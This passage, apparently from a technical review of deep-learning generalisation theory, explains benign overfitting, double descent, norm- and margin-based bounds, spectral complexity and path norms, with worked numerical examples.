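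These results leave little room for a useful bound on the gap. In the two-class example, the training error is zero and the test error is at least 40%, so a bound must be at least 40 points to be correct and no more than 50 to be useful. Belkin notes that no general bounds are known to be this tight, and that a measure of capacity would have to reflect the amount of noise in the labels. Later work has proved formal limits on such bounds. In Belkin's view, Zhang's experiments alone do not rule out margin bounds when the best possible error is close to zero.

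Belkin also gives a geometric reason why a function can fit a wrong label and still be right nearly everywhere else. In his example, a triangle has a training example at each corner. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but one corner is wrongly labelled −1. The classifier uses the sign of the flat surface that passes through the three labels. It is wrong only in a half-size copy of the triangle at the bad corner, which covers a quarter of the area. In d dimensions, the counterpart of a triangle has d + 1 corners, and the wrong region takes up 1/2ᵈ of its volume, which is less than a thousandth in ten dimensions.

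Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for linear prediction of a number. With more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit noisy training data exactly, and they studied the one with the smallest norm. The result depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components, and define two ways of counting the directions that remain after the first k:

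q(k) = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

Q(k) = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both counts equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which q(k) is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise in the training labels then adds

k*/n + n/Q(k*)

times the variance of the noise to the expected squared error. For this to be small, there must be few strong directions compared with n, and far more than n weak ones. The total variance must also be small compared with n, relative to the largest variance, or the fit distorts the true pattern.

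For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Here k* is 10, and the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001, so the noise adds very little error. The million weak coordinates identify each training example like a fingerprint, and the weights use them to fit the noise in the labels. A new input has different weak coordinates, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. With only 1,000 weak directions, the noise would add substantial error.

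In some settings, fitting noise is harmless only under narrow conditions. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the kth has a fixed variance proportional to 1/(kᵃ lnᵇ(k+1)), the harm disappears as n grows only when a = 1 and b > 1. Many more patterns of variance make the harm disappear when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. The theorem covers only linear regression. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), a set of lectures, reports that the effect of fitting noise in practice is usually between harmless and harmful, and much closer to harmless.

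### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error falls and then rises as a model class grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it often falls a second time. They trained a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stayed at random values, on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added hidden units, the test error followed the usual U shape, peaking at 10,000 units, where the network could only just fit the training set. At this interpolation threshold, the network had no predictive ability. Beyond it, the error fell again and dropped below the bottom of the U. Networks with both layers trained gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits, with the threshold at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

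Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the norm of the weights. At the threshold, essentially only one function in the class fits the data, and it may be contorted. A larger class contains that function and many others that fit equally well, so the smallest norm among them can fall but not rise. In an example with ten data points on a line, the norm of the fitted weights was about 695 with 40 random ReLU units and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve from the larger network looked much smoother. This explanation is compatible with fitting random labels, because a class past the threshold can fit them and still contain a smooth function that fits the real ones.

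A smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST labels exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. There is also some dispute about what the curve shows. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2023 work by Curth and others, who counted the effective number of parameters differently and recovered the classical U shape for several methods, though they did not examine deep networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the curve as well understood in linear, random-feature and kernel models, but says a complete theory is still missing.

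### How researchers read the result in 2026

The meaning of "overfitting" has changed since 2016. It used to cover both fitting the training data too closely and predicting badly as a result. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) keeps only the first meaning, because fitting the training data too closely does not always lead to bad predictions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, which barely affects predictions, from tempered overfitting, which clearly hurts them, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them. Overfitting at the peak of the double descent curve is catastrophic.

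Researchers disagree about how much remains to be explained. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reproduces benign overfitting and double descent with simple linear models, and argues that existing theory explains both if we set aside VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks don't contradict the classical theorems, because networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. But they consider the newer explanations incomplete. According to these explanations, training picks a simple function among the many that fit the data. A classical theorem links the simplicity of a model class to a small gap between training and test error, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Whether a preference for simple functions helps may also depend on the data. They cite evidence that the preference built into ReLU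 networks suits image classification but not tabular data.

In their view, norm-based bounds still belong to the classical theory. Such a bound applies uniform convergence to the smaller class of networks whose norm is no larger than that of the trained network.

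## Weight norms as a measure of complexity

A norm-based bound is easiest to derive for a linear predictor, which has no hidden units and computes a weighted sum w·x of the input's coordinates. The usual measure of the predictor's complexity is the Euclidean norm ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

### Linear predictors

Take all linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ M, and suppose that no input has a Euclidean norm above s. The agreement between a predictor's outputs and the random signs is w·z, where z = (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, go through the standard derivation. For a given z, the best w points in the same direction as z and has norm M, so the best agreement is M‖z‖. The average of ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared input norms divided by n², because every cross term contains a product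 σᵢσⱼ that is +1 as often as −1. That average is at most s²/n, so the average of ‖z‖ is at most s/√n, and

R̂ ≤ M · s / √n.

In the margin bound for two labels, the complexity term is 2Ms/(γ√n), which does not depend on the dimension d, the number of weights in the predictor. For M = 10, s = 1, γ = 1 and n = 50,000 examples, it is about 9 percentage points.

The dimension can still enter through s. If each of the 2,352 numbers in a cropped CIFAR10 image can be as large as 1, the norm of the image can reach 48.5. A different norm avoids this. The ℓ1 norm of w is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If it is at most M, and no input coordinate exceeds B in absolute value, then

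R̂ ≤ M · B · √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof. The best w now puts all of its allowed norm on the coordinate of z with the largest absolute value, so the complexity depends on the largest absolute value among d random sums. That maximum grows very slowly with d. The factor √(2 ln(2d)) is 4.1 for 2,352 coordinates and 5.4 for a million.

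Which bound is tighter depends on the weights. Take n = 50,000, d = 2,352 and B = 1. For a predictor that uses a single pixel with weight 1, both norms are 1, and the limit on R̂ is 0.018 with the ℓ1 norm and 0.22 with the Euclidean norm. If the predictor spreads its weight evenly over all pixels and keeps a Euclidean norm of 1, its ℓ1 norm is 48.5, so the ℓ1 limit rises to 0.89 while the Euclidean limit stays at 0.22. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved upper and lower bounds of this kind for all ℓp norms, including these two, in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*.

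### Slicing a class by norm

These bounds need a value of M chosen before the data arrive, but the norm of the trained weights is known only after training. We can't avoid choosing M by using the class of all linear predictors, because its Rademacher complexity is infinite. The solution is to divide that class into subclasses. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general method, which is to pick a complexity measure and bound the generalisation gap of a trained predictor by the capacity of the class of predictors that are no more complex by that measure.

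For example, slice k can contain all weight vectors with norm at most 2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a bound that may fail with probability δ/2ᵏ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and one can use the bound for the smallest slice that contains the trained weights. Rounding the norm up to a power of two at most doubles the complexity term for norms above 1. Dividing δ among the slices adds little to the bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it raises the confidence term for a norm of up to 1,024 from 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points.

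Ebtekar and colleagues argue that predictors with small weights seem inherently easier to learn only because the usual proof slices the class by norm. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs average that function's contribution to zero. The weight vectors within distance M of a fixed vector w₀ therefore satisfy the same bound as those within distance M of zero, however large the norm of w₀. The proof could slice the class around any w₀ chosen in advance. Slicing around zero gives a useful limit on test error only if weights near zero fit the data well, which the theorem does not guarantee.

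### Similar inputs with different labels

To see why some labels need larger weights than others, let x₁ = (1, 0.1) and x₂ = (1, −0.1) be two training inputs, each labelled +1 or −1. Let w be the smallest weight vector that gives each input its label as output.

Suppose a linear model has to fit the inputs x₁ = (1, 0.1) and x₂ = (1, −0.1) exactly. If both labels are +1, the equations are w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 0.1w₂ = 1, and the solution is w = (1, 0), with norm 1. If x₁ has the label +1 and x₂ has −1, the solution is w = (0, 10), with norm 10. The inputs have the same first coordinate, so only the small second coordinate can separate them, and its weight has to be large.

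For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the outputs differ by w·(x₁ − x₂), which cannot exceed ‖w‖ times the distance between the inputs. In this example the distance is 0.2 and the outputs must differ by 2, so ‖w‖ must be at least 10. When similar inputs have the same label, as they usually do in real data, a small norm can be enough. With random labels from two classes, half of all similar pairs have conflicting labels.

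Both solutions have a margin of 1 on both inputs, but the bound's complexity term is ten times larger for the solution with norm 10 than for the other. Since the term shrinks as 1/√n, it takes a hundred times as many examples to bring it down to the same value.

### The smallest weights that fit the data

When many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly, gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, ends at the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

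In Zhang and colleagues' argument, each update adds a multiple of a training input to w, so w is always a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels. Any other exact solution differs from it by a vector v that gives an output of zero on every training input. Since v is orthogonal to all the inputs, it is also orthogonal to w, so the other solution has the larger squared norm ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

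Suppose the only training example is a mango of colour 0.6 and softness 0.8 with the target output 1. The weights (1.67, 0), (0, 1.25) and (0.6, 0.8) all fit it, with norms of 1.67, 1.25 and 1. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction of the input, so it reaches (0.6, 0.8). If it starts from (0, 1), it ends at (0.12, 1.16), which has a norm of 1.17 but lies only 0.2 from the starting point. In general, gradient descent finds the exact solution closest to where it began. A bound whose slices are centred on the starting point uses the distance from that point in place of the norm.

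Zhang's team tested how far this preference for small norms explains good generalisation. The argument also applies to kernel machines, which are linear predictors on a transformed version of the input, and the team solved the equations for an exact fit directly. On the MNIST digits, adding a penalty on the norm did not improve the test error. When the team deliberately built solutions that predict badly, for example by also forcing the model to fit random labels on the test images, the norm was significantly larger than the minimum. So among solutions that use the same features, a larger norm went with worse predictions.

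The relationship did not hold across different features, since the wavelet transform that halved the test error also raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The bound depends on the product of the weight norm and the input norm, so smaller transformed inputs could make up for larger weights. With a Gaussian kernel, however, every transformed input has norm 1. For 60,000 examples and a margin of 1, the complexity term would then be about 180 points for the norm of 220 and 320 points for 390. Both values are vacuous because they exceed 100 points, and the larger one belongs to the model with the lower test error.

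Features also mattered more than the norm penalty on CIFAR10. A Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels had a test error of 46%. First passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding an ℓ2 penalty reduced it to 15%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm is only a very small part of the explanation for generalisation.

### Products of layer norms

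In the 1990s, theory suggested that a neural network needs at least as many training examples as weights, up to a constant factor, yet networks often did well with far fewer. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, considers networks with any number of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. The absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A.

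Bartlett replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of points on which the class can produce every combination of two labels with a margin of at least γ. For a network of depth 2 with unlimited units, the VC dimension can be infinite while the fat-shattering dimension is finite. The resulting limit on the gap between test error and the share of training examples that the network fails to classify with margin γ is, for a fixed γ and apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

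(cA)^(D(D+1)/2) · √( ln d / n ),

where c is a constant. The number of weights has disappeared, but depth is very expensive. If cA is 2, the first factor is 8 for depth 2, 64 for depth 3 and 32,768 for depth 5.

This result does not cover ReLU networks, whose outputs have no upper limit. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved bounds for them that multiply one norm per weight matrix. Two choices of norm are common:

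- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the matrix.
- The per-unit ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, which means the largest row sum.

The mango network from the first section has a first matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a second matrix (1, −2). Its Frobenius norms are 2 and 2.24, with a product of 4.47. Its per-unit ℓ1 norms are 2 and 3, with a product of 6. If the product of either kind of norm is limited, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most 2^(D−1) times that limit, times the complexity of linear predictors with norm 1. This bound does not depend on the network's width.

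The per-unit Euclidean norm lacks this property. Suppose a unit receives a single weight of 1 from a hidden unit. If we replace that hidden unit with 100 copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01, the function stays the same and the absolute values of the incoming weights still add up to 1, but their Euclidean norm falls to 0.1. A sufficiently wide network can therefore have tiny per-unit Euclidean norms without losing any flexibility. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for networks of depth 3 or more, limiting these norms does not limit capacity unless the width is limited too.

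The factor 2^(D−1) comes from removing the ReLUs one layer at a time, with a factor of 2 for each. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, rearranged the proof so that the factors of 2 accumulate inside a logarithm. For Frobenius norms they obtained

R̂ ≤ ( √(2 ln 2 · D) + 1 ) · (product of the Frobenius norms) · s / √n.

At depth 10, the factor multiplying the product of norms is 4.7, compared with 512 in the older bound. The product still grows exponentially with depth if each layer has a norm above 1, and Golowich and colleagues showed that some dependence on a product of norms is generally unavoidable.

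### The spectral margin bound

A large matrix can have a high Frobenius norm even if it barely changes its input. The 512 × 512 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is 22.6, and the product of the norms of three such layers is about 11,600. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so it is 1 for the identity. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the factor by which a network can move two inputs apart. A network of any depth that gives x₁ = (1, 0.1) and x₂ = (1, −0.1) opposite labels with margin 1 must therefore have a product of spectral norms of at least 10.

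Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound on this product. For each matrix Wᵢ, let ‖Wᵢ‖ be its spectral norm, and let qᵢ be the sum of the Euclidean norms of its rows divided by ‖Wᵢ‖. The spectral complexity of the network is

S = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_D‖ · ( q₁^(2/3) + q₂^(2/3) + … + q_D^(2/3) )^(3/2).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

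test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( s · S / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the width. The bound works for any number of classes, and γ can be chosen after training.

In the mango network the spectral norms are 2 and 2.24, q₁ is 1.41 and q₂ is 1, so S is about 15.2. The correction factor that contains the qᵢ matters because Golowich and colleagues proved that no bound based on spectral norms alone can be independent of the width. The complexity of a class of networks constrained only by spectral norms can grow with the square root of the width.

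The correction also makes the bound depend on depth. Each qᵢ is at least 1, so the factor is at least D^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues note that even if the product of spectral norms stays constant, the bound becomes trivial once the depth is of the order of the cube root of n, which is about 37 for 50,000 examples.

Bartlett and colleagues allow a reference matrix, chosen before training, to be subtracted from each Wᵢ in the row norms. This can reduce the factor when a good network is likely to be close to a known one. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, they suggest the identity as the reference. The three identity layers have an S of about 2,700 without reference matrices and 0 with them. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same freedom for linear predictors, where the slices can be centred on any fixed weights.

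### Changing the norm without changing the predictions

The product of layer norms is a flawed measure of complexity because we can change it without changing any prediction, either by multiplying all the weights by the same number or by rescaling a single hidden unit. The table shows both changes for the mango network. The margin is for a good mango of colour 0.8 and softness 0.3.

| | Original | All weights doubled | First hidden unit rescaled by 10 |
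|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 4.47 | 17.9 | 28.5 |
| The same, divided by the margin | 8.9 | 8.9 | 56.9 |
| Product of per-unit ℓ1 norms | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| The same, divided by the margin | 12 | 12 | 84 |

Overall scale matters in practice because most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. For two labels, the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further. As Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, the final norm then mainly reflects how long training lasted, so comparing the raw norms of networks trained by different methods is meaningless.

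Dividing by the margin solves this problem. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores, and therefore the margins, by cᴰ. It also multiplies the product of layer norms by cᴰ, so the ratio doesn't change. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the ratio of norm to margin is also the relevant quantity for linear predictors. In the example with opposite labels, (0, 10) has a margin of 1 and (0, 100) has a margin of 10, so the ratio is 10 for both.

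Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that when a linear predictor trains on data it can classify perfectly, the norm of w goes to infinity but its direction converges to the one with the largest margin for its norm. The smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 on every example have the same direction, so it is the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution for squared error. The convergence is very slow, which may explain why training beyond zero training error can still help. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines this result with margin bounds to explain why such predictors generalise when the data allow a large margin.

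For deep networks, the norm that training favours depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies networks with smooth activation functions in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It shows that, if the direction of the weights converges, gradient descent tends towards a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm of all the weights, Adam relative to the largest absolute value of any weight, and Muon relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. The proofs show only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, so the margin may not be the largest possible. A bound that uses one norm may therefore be loose for a network whose optimiser favoured another.

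In a version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR10, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. Such comparisons need one margin for the whole training set, and the smallest margin depends too heavily on a single odd example. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore used the margin that 5% of training examples fall below. Their results barely changed for percentages between 0.1% and 10%.

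Dividing by the margin does not remove the effect of rescaling. In the last column of the table, the incoming weights of the first hidden unit grow from (1, −1) to (10, −10), and its outgoing weight shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The ReLU turns ten times the input into ten times the output, so the two changes cancel for every mango. The margin stays the same, but the Frobenius product is more than six times larger and the ℓ1 product seven times larger. Increasing the factor further would make both products arbitrarily large.

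Products of layer norms do not change when one layer is multiplied by a constant and another is divided by it, but they can change when single units are rescaled. For example, multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 raises the sum of squared weights from 9 to about 400 but leaves the products the same. Taking the smallest product that any rescaling achieves also removes the effect of rescaling single units. This is legitimate because all the rescaled networks compute the same function and so have the same generalisation gap. For per-unit ℓ1 norms, this minimum is the path norm.

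## What path norm is and how it is computed

A path through a network starts at one coordinate of the input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at an output. Multiplying the weights along the path gives its path product, and path norm measures the total size of all the path products. Neyshabur and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. Two versions are common:

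ℓ1 path norm: r = sum over all paths of |w₁ · w₂ · … · w_D|

ℓ2 path norm: √( sum over all paths of (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_D)² )

Here w₁, …, w_D are the weights along one path. "Path norm" on its own means the ℓ1 version. In a linear predictor every path is a single weight, so r is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

Path norm is computed over whole paths because the effect of a weight depends on the weights that come after it. A huge weight into a hidden unit has little effect if all the weights out of that unit are tiny.

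### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output. The weights into A are (1, −2) and the weights into B are (3, 0). The output unit gives A the weight 2 and B the weight −1, so the network computes

f(x) = 2 max(x₁ − 2x₂, 0) − max(3x₁, 0).

It has four paths:

| Path | Path product |
|---|---|
| x₁ → A → output | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| x₂ → A → output | −2 × 2 = −4 |
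| x₁ → B → output | 3 × (−1) = −3 |
| x₂ → B → output | 0 × (−1) = 0 |

The ℓ1 path norm is 2 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 9, and the ℓ2 path norm is √(4 + 16 + 9) = √29, or about 5.4.

Now rescale A by 10, so that its incoming weights become (10, −20) and its outgoing weight becomes 0.2. The function stays the same.

| | Original | A rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 19 | 510 |
| Product of per-unit ℓ1 norms | 3 × 3 = 9 | 30 × 1.2 = 36 |
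| ℓ1 path norm | 9 | 9 |
| ℓ2 path norm | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Every path through A contains exactly one weight into A and one weight out of it, so the factor of 10 cancels in each path product. The same holds for any hidden unit in a network of any depth.

Path norm grows with the overall scale of the weights, as a product of layer norms does, so the useful quantity is again the ratio of path norm to margin, r/γ.

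The ℓ2 version has the same weakness in wide networks as the per-unit Euclidean norm. Replacing A with 100 copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.02, lowers the ℓ2 path norm from 5.4 to 3.0 but leaves the function and the ℓ1 path norm unchanged.

### Computing path norm in one pass

Real networks have too many paths to list. The number of paths in a fully connected network is the product of its layer sizes, including the input and output. The network with three hidden layers that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 has 2,352 × 512 × 512 × 512 × 10 paths, or about 3.2 trillion, but only about 1.7 million weights. ResNet18, a residual image classifier with 18 layers, has around 10⁵³ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026).

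Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) pointed out in *Path-SGD* that a single pass through the network is enough to compute the path norm. With every weight replaced by its absolute value and every input coordinate set to 1, the path norm is the sum of the network's outputs. In the example, A computes 1 + 2 = 3 and B computes 3 + 0 = 3, so the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9.

This works because none of the numbers in the pass is negative, so every ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged. The value at each unit is then the sum of the absolute path products of all the paths that end there, and the next layer only has to extend those paths by one weight. In matrix form,

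r = 1ᵀ |W_D| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| 1,

where 1 is a list of ones and the bars apply to each entry separately. For the ℓ2 version, square the weights instead and take the square root at the end. In the example, A computes 5, B computes 9 and the output is 4 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 29.

The recipe fails for networks with max-pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of a group of values. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Suppose one input feeds two units, a max-pooling unit takes the larger of their values, and all the weights are 1. The two paths each have a product of 1, so the path norm is 2, but the pass computes max(1, 1) = 1. Replacing each max-pooling unit with a plain sum during the pass fixes this. With that change, the computation took 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on a single GPU (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues,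 2024, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*).

### The smallest product of per-unit norms

In a layered network with one output, the path norm is the smallest product of per-unit ℓ1 norms that any rescaling can achieve. Neyshabur and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced path norm.

First, the path norm never exceeds the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums. In the pass with absolute weights, no unit in the first layer can exceed the largest row sum of |W₁|, no unit in the second can exceed that number times the largest row sum of |W₂|, and so on up to the output. Since rescaling leaves the path norm unchanged, the path norm is also no larger than the product computed from any rescaled version of the network.

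It remains to find a rescaling for which the two are equal. Starting from the input side, divide the incoming weights of each hidden unit by their ℓ1 norm, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Every hidden unit then has a norm of 1 and also a value of 1 in the pass. The value of the output unit, which is the path norm, therefore equals the sum of its own absolute weights. The product of per-unit norms is the same number, because all its other factors are 1. (If all the weights into a hidden unit are zero, the unit never outputs anything but 0, and we can set its outgoing weights to zero as well.)

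In the version of the example where the weights into A are (10, −20), this procedure changes them to (1/3, −2/3) and raises A's outgoing weight from 0.2 to 6. It changes the weights into B to (1, 0) and B's outgoing weight to −3. The output unit's norm is then 6 + 3 = 9, and the product is also 9.

Without rescaling, the product of per-unit norms can be far larger than the path norm. Suppose unit A has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0, while unit B has incoming weights of 0 and an outgoing weight of 100. The network outputs 0 for every input and its path norm is 0, but the product is 10,000. This happens because the product multiplies the largest norm in each layer, even when no path of nonzero weights connects the units that have them.

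For networks with several outputs, Gonon and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that uses the largest path norm of any single output instead of the total.

### Path products and on/off patterns

A ReLU unit either passes its weighted sum on unchanged or outputs 0. For a given input, every hidden unit is therefore either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is just a chain of matrix multiplications, and multiplying them out gives one term per path:

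f(x) = sum over all paths p of (path product of p) · a_p(x) · (input coordinate where p starts)

Here a_p(x) is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is on for the input x, and 0 otherwise. The path products depend only on the weights. The input affects the output through its coordinates and the on/off pattern.

For x = (1, 0.2), both hidden units in the example are on. The formula gives 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = −1.8, and running the network directly also gives 2 × 0.6 − 3 = −1.8.

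A network's path products do not fully determine the function it computes. For example, the one-unit networks max(x, 0) and −max(−x, 0) both have a single path with product 1, but the first is zero for negative inputs and the second is zero for positive inputs. Two networks of the same shape compute the same function if they have the same path products and their weights have the same signs.

### Path norm as a limit on slope

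The formula also shows how quickly the output can change. Wherever the on/off pattern stays the same, the function is linear, and its slope in each input coordinate is the sum of the products of the active paths that start there. The example has four patterns:

| Units that are on | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 − 3 = −1 | −4 | 5 |
| A only | 2 | −4 | 6 |
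| B only | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no coordinate changes by more than some amount t within one of these regions, the output changes by at most t times the number in the last column. That number can never exceed the path norm, which adds up the absolute values of all the path products. A straight line between two inputs crosses only finitely many regions, and the function has no jumps at the boundaries, so the changes add up to

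|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ r · (largest difference between x and x′ in any coordinate).

Gonon and colleagues proved this for a broad class of networks, including those with several outputs. In the example, the output can change by at most 6 times the largest change in a coordinate, and the bound is 9 times that change.

The bound also limits the scores themselves. A network without biases outputs 0 when the input is 0, so |f(x)| ≤ rB if no coordinate of x exceeds B in absolute value. For B = 1, the scores in the example range from −3 to 4, while the bound allows −9 to 9.

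Gonon and colleagues showed in 2024 that path products also bound the difference between the outputs of two networks, provided the networks have the same shape and no weight is positive in one and negative in the other. The outputs differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their path products, times the largest input coordinate (or times 1, if that is larger). This bound is easy to compute for pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. Pruning can only remove path products, so the sum of the differences is the drop in path norm. In the example, removing the weight 3 into B lowers the path norm from 9 to 6, so the output changes by at most 3 for inputs between −1 and 1. The condition on signs is necessary, as the two one-unit networks with the same path product show.

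### Cancellation and paths that are never active together

Path norm adds up the paths as if they were all active at once and all pushed the output in the same direction, so it can make a network seem more complex than it is.

Paths can cancel in a network's output but still add to its path norm. In the worked example, the path products 2 and −3 partly cancel when both units are on. The network 100 max(x, 0) − 100 max(x, 0) always outputs 0, but its path norm is 200, and no rescaling reduces it. Path norm is therefore a property of the weights, not of the function they compute.

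Path norm counts all paths, even those that are never active together. For example, the network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) computes the absolute value of x, whose slope is never steeper than 1. The network's path norm is 2 because it includes both the path for positive inputs and the one for negative inputs. Max-pooling adds to this overcounting, since a pooling unit that picks the largest of nine values activates only one ninth of the paths that run into it. Gonon and colleagues note that a bound could be tighter if it depended on the slopes that typically occur on the data instead of on all the paths together.

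Sharing a unit also doesn't reduce path norm. If a unit in an early layer feeds two units in the next layer, replacing it with a separate copy for each leaves the path norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that every function has a network with the lowest possible path norm for its depth in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other unit. They regarded this as a drawback, since deep networks supposedly work well because later units share general-purpose features.

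### Biases, skip connections and attention

The original definition covered networks without pooling and with a single output. Gonon and colleagues extended it to most of the components of modern image classifiers:

- A bias adds paths that start at the unit with the bias. Giving A a bias of 0.5 adds a path with product 0.5 × 2 = 1, which raises the path norm from 9 to 10. Rescaling a unit now has to multiply its bias too.
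- A skip connection, which lets a signal bypass some layers, adds shorter paths. A direct connection from x₁ to the output with weight 4 would add 4 to the path norm.
- A convolutional layer counts as a fully connected layer in which many weights are equal and many others are zero.
- Average-pooling counts as a layer with fixed weights, and batch normalisation as an ordinary layer once training is over.
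- In max-pooling, a path is active only if it comes through the unit with the largest value.

This covers residual networks such as ResNet18, but not attention, the central operation in the transformers used in today's language models. Attention computes some of its multipliers from the input, so the output is no longer a sum of fixed path products that are switched on and off. Lebeurrier and colleagues still listed transformers as future work in 2026.

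Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many recent networks use in place of ReLU, also fall outside the definition. Multiplying their input by 10 does not multiply their output by exactly 10, so rescaling the weights changes the function the network computes. In experiments by Lebeurrier and colleagues, the change was small.

### Basis paths

A network has far more paths than weights, so its path products can't all vary independently. In *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, Verbockhaven (2026) gives an elementary proof that, for almost all weights, the number of independent directions in which the path products can change equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit removes one direction because rescaling it doesn't change any path product. For the CIFAR10 network with 3.2 trillion paths, this leaves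 about 1.7 million directions.

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, argued that a capacity measure should therefore use only a small set of independent paths, called basis paths, from which one can calculate all the others. Their smallest example has one hidden unit with three inputs and two outputs. It has five weights and six paths, of which four are basis paths. Say the incoming weights are 1, 2 and 3 and the outgoing weights are 2 and 5. The path products are then

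| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 2 | 5 |
| From input 2 | 4 | 10 |
| From input 3 | 6 | 15 |

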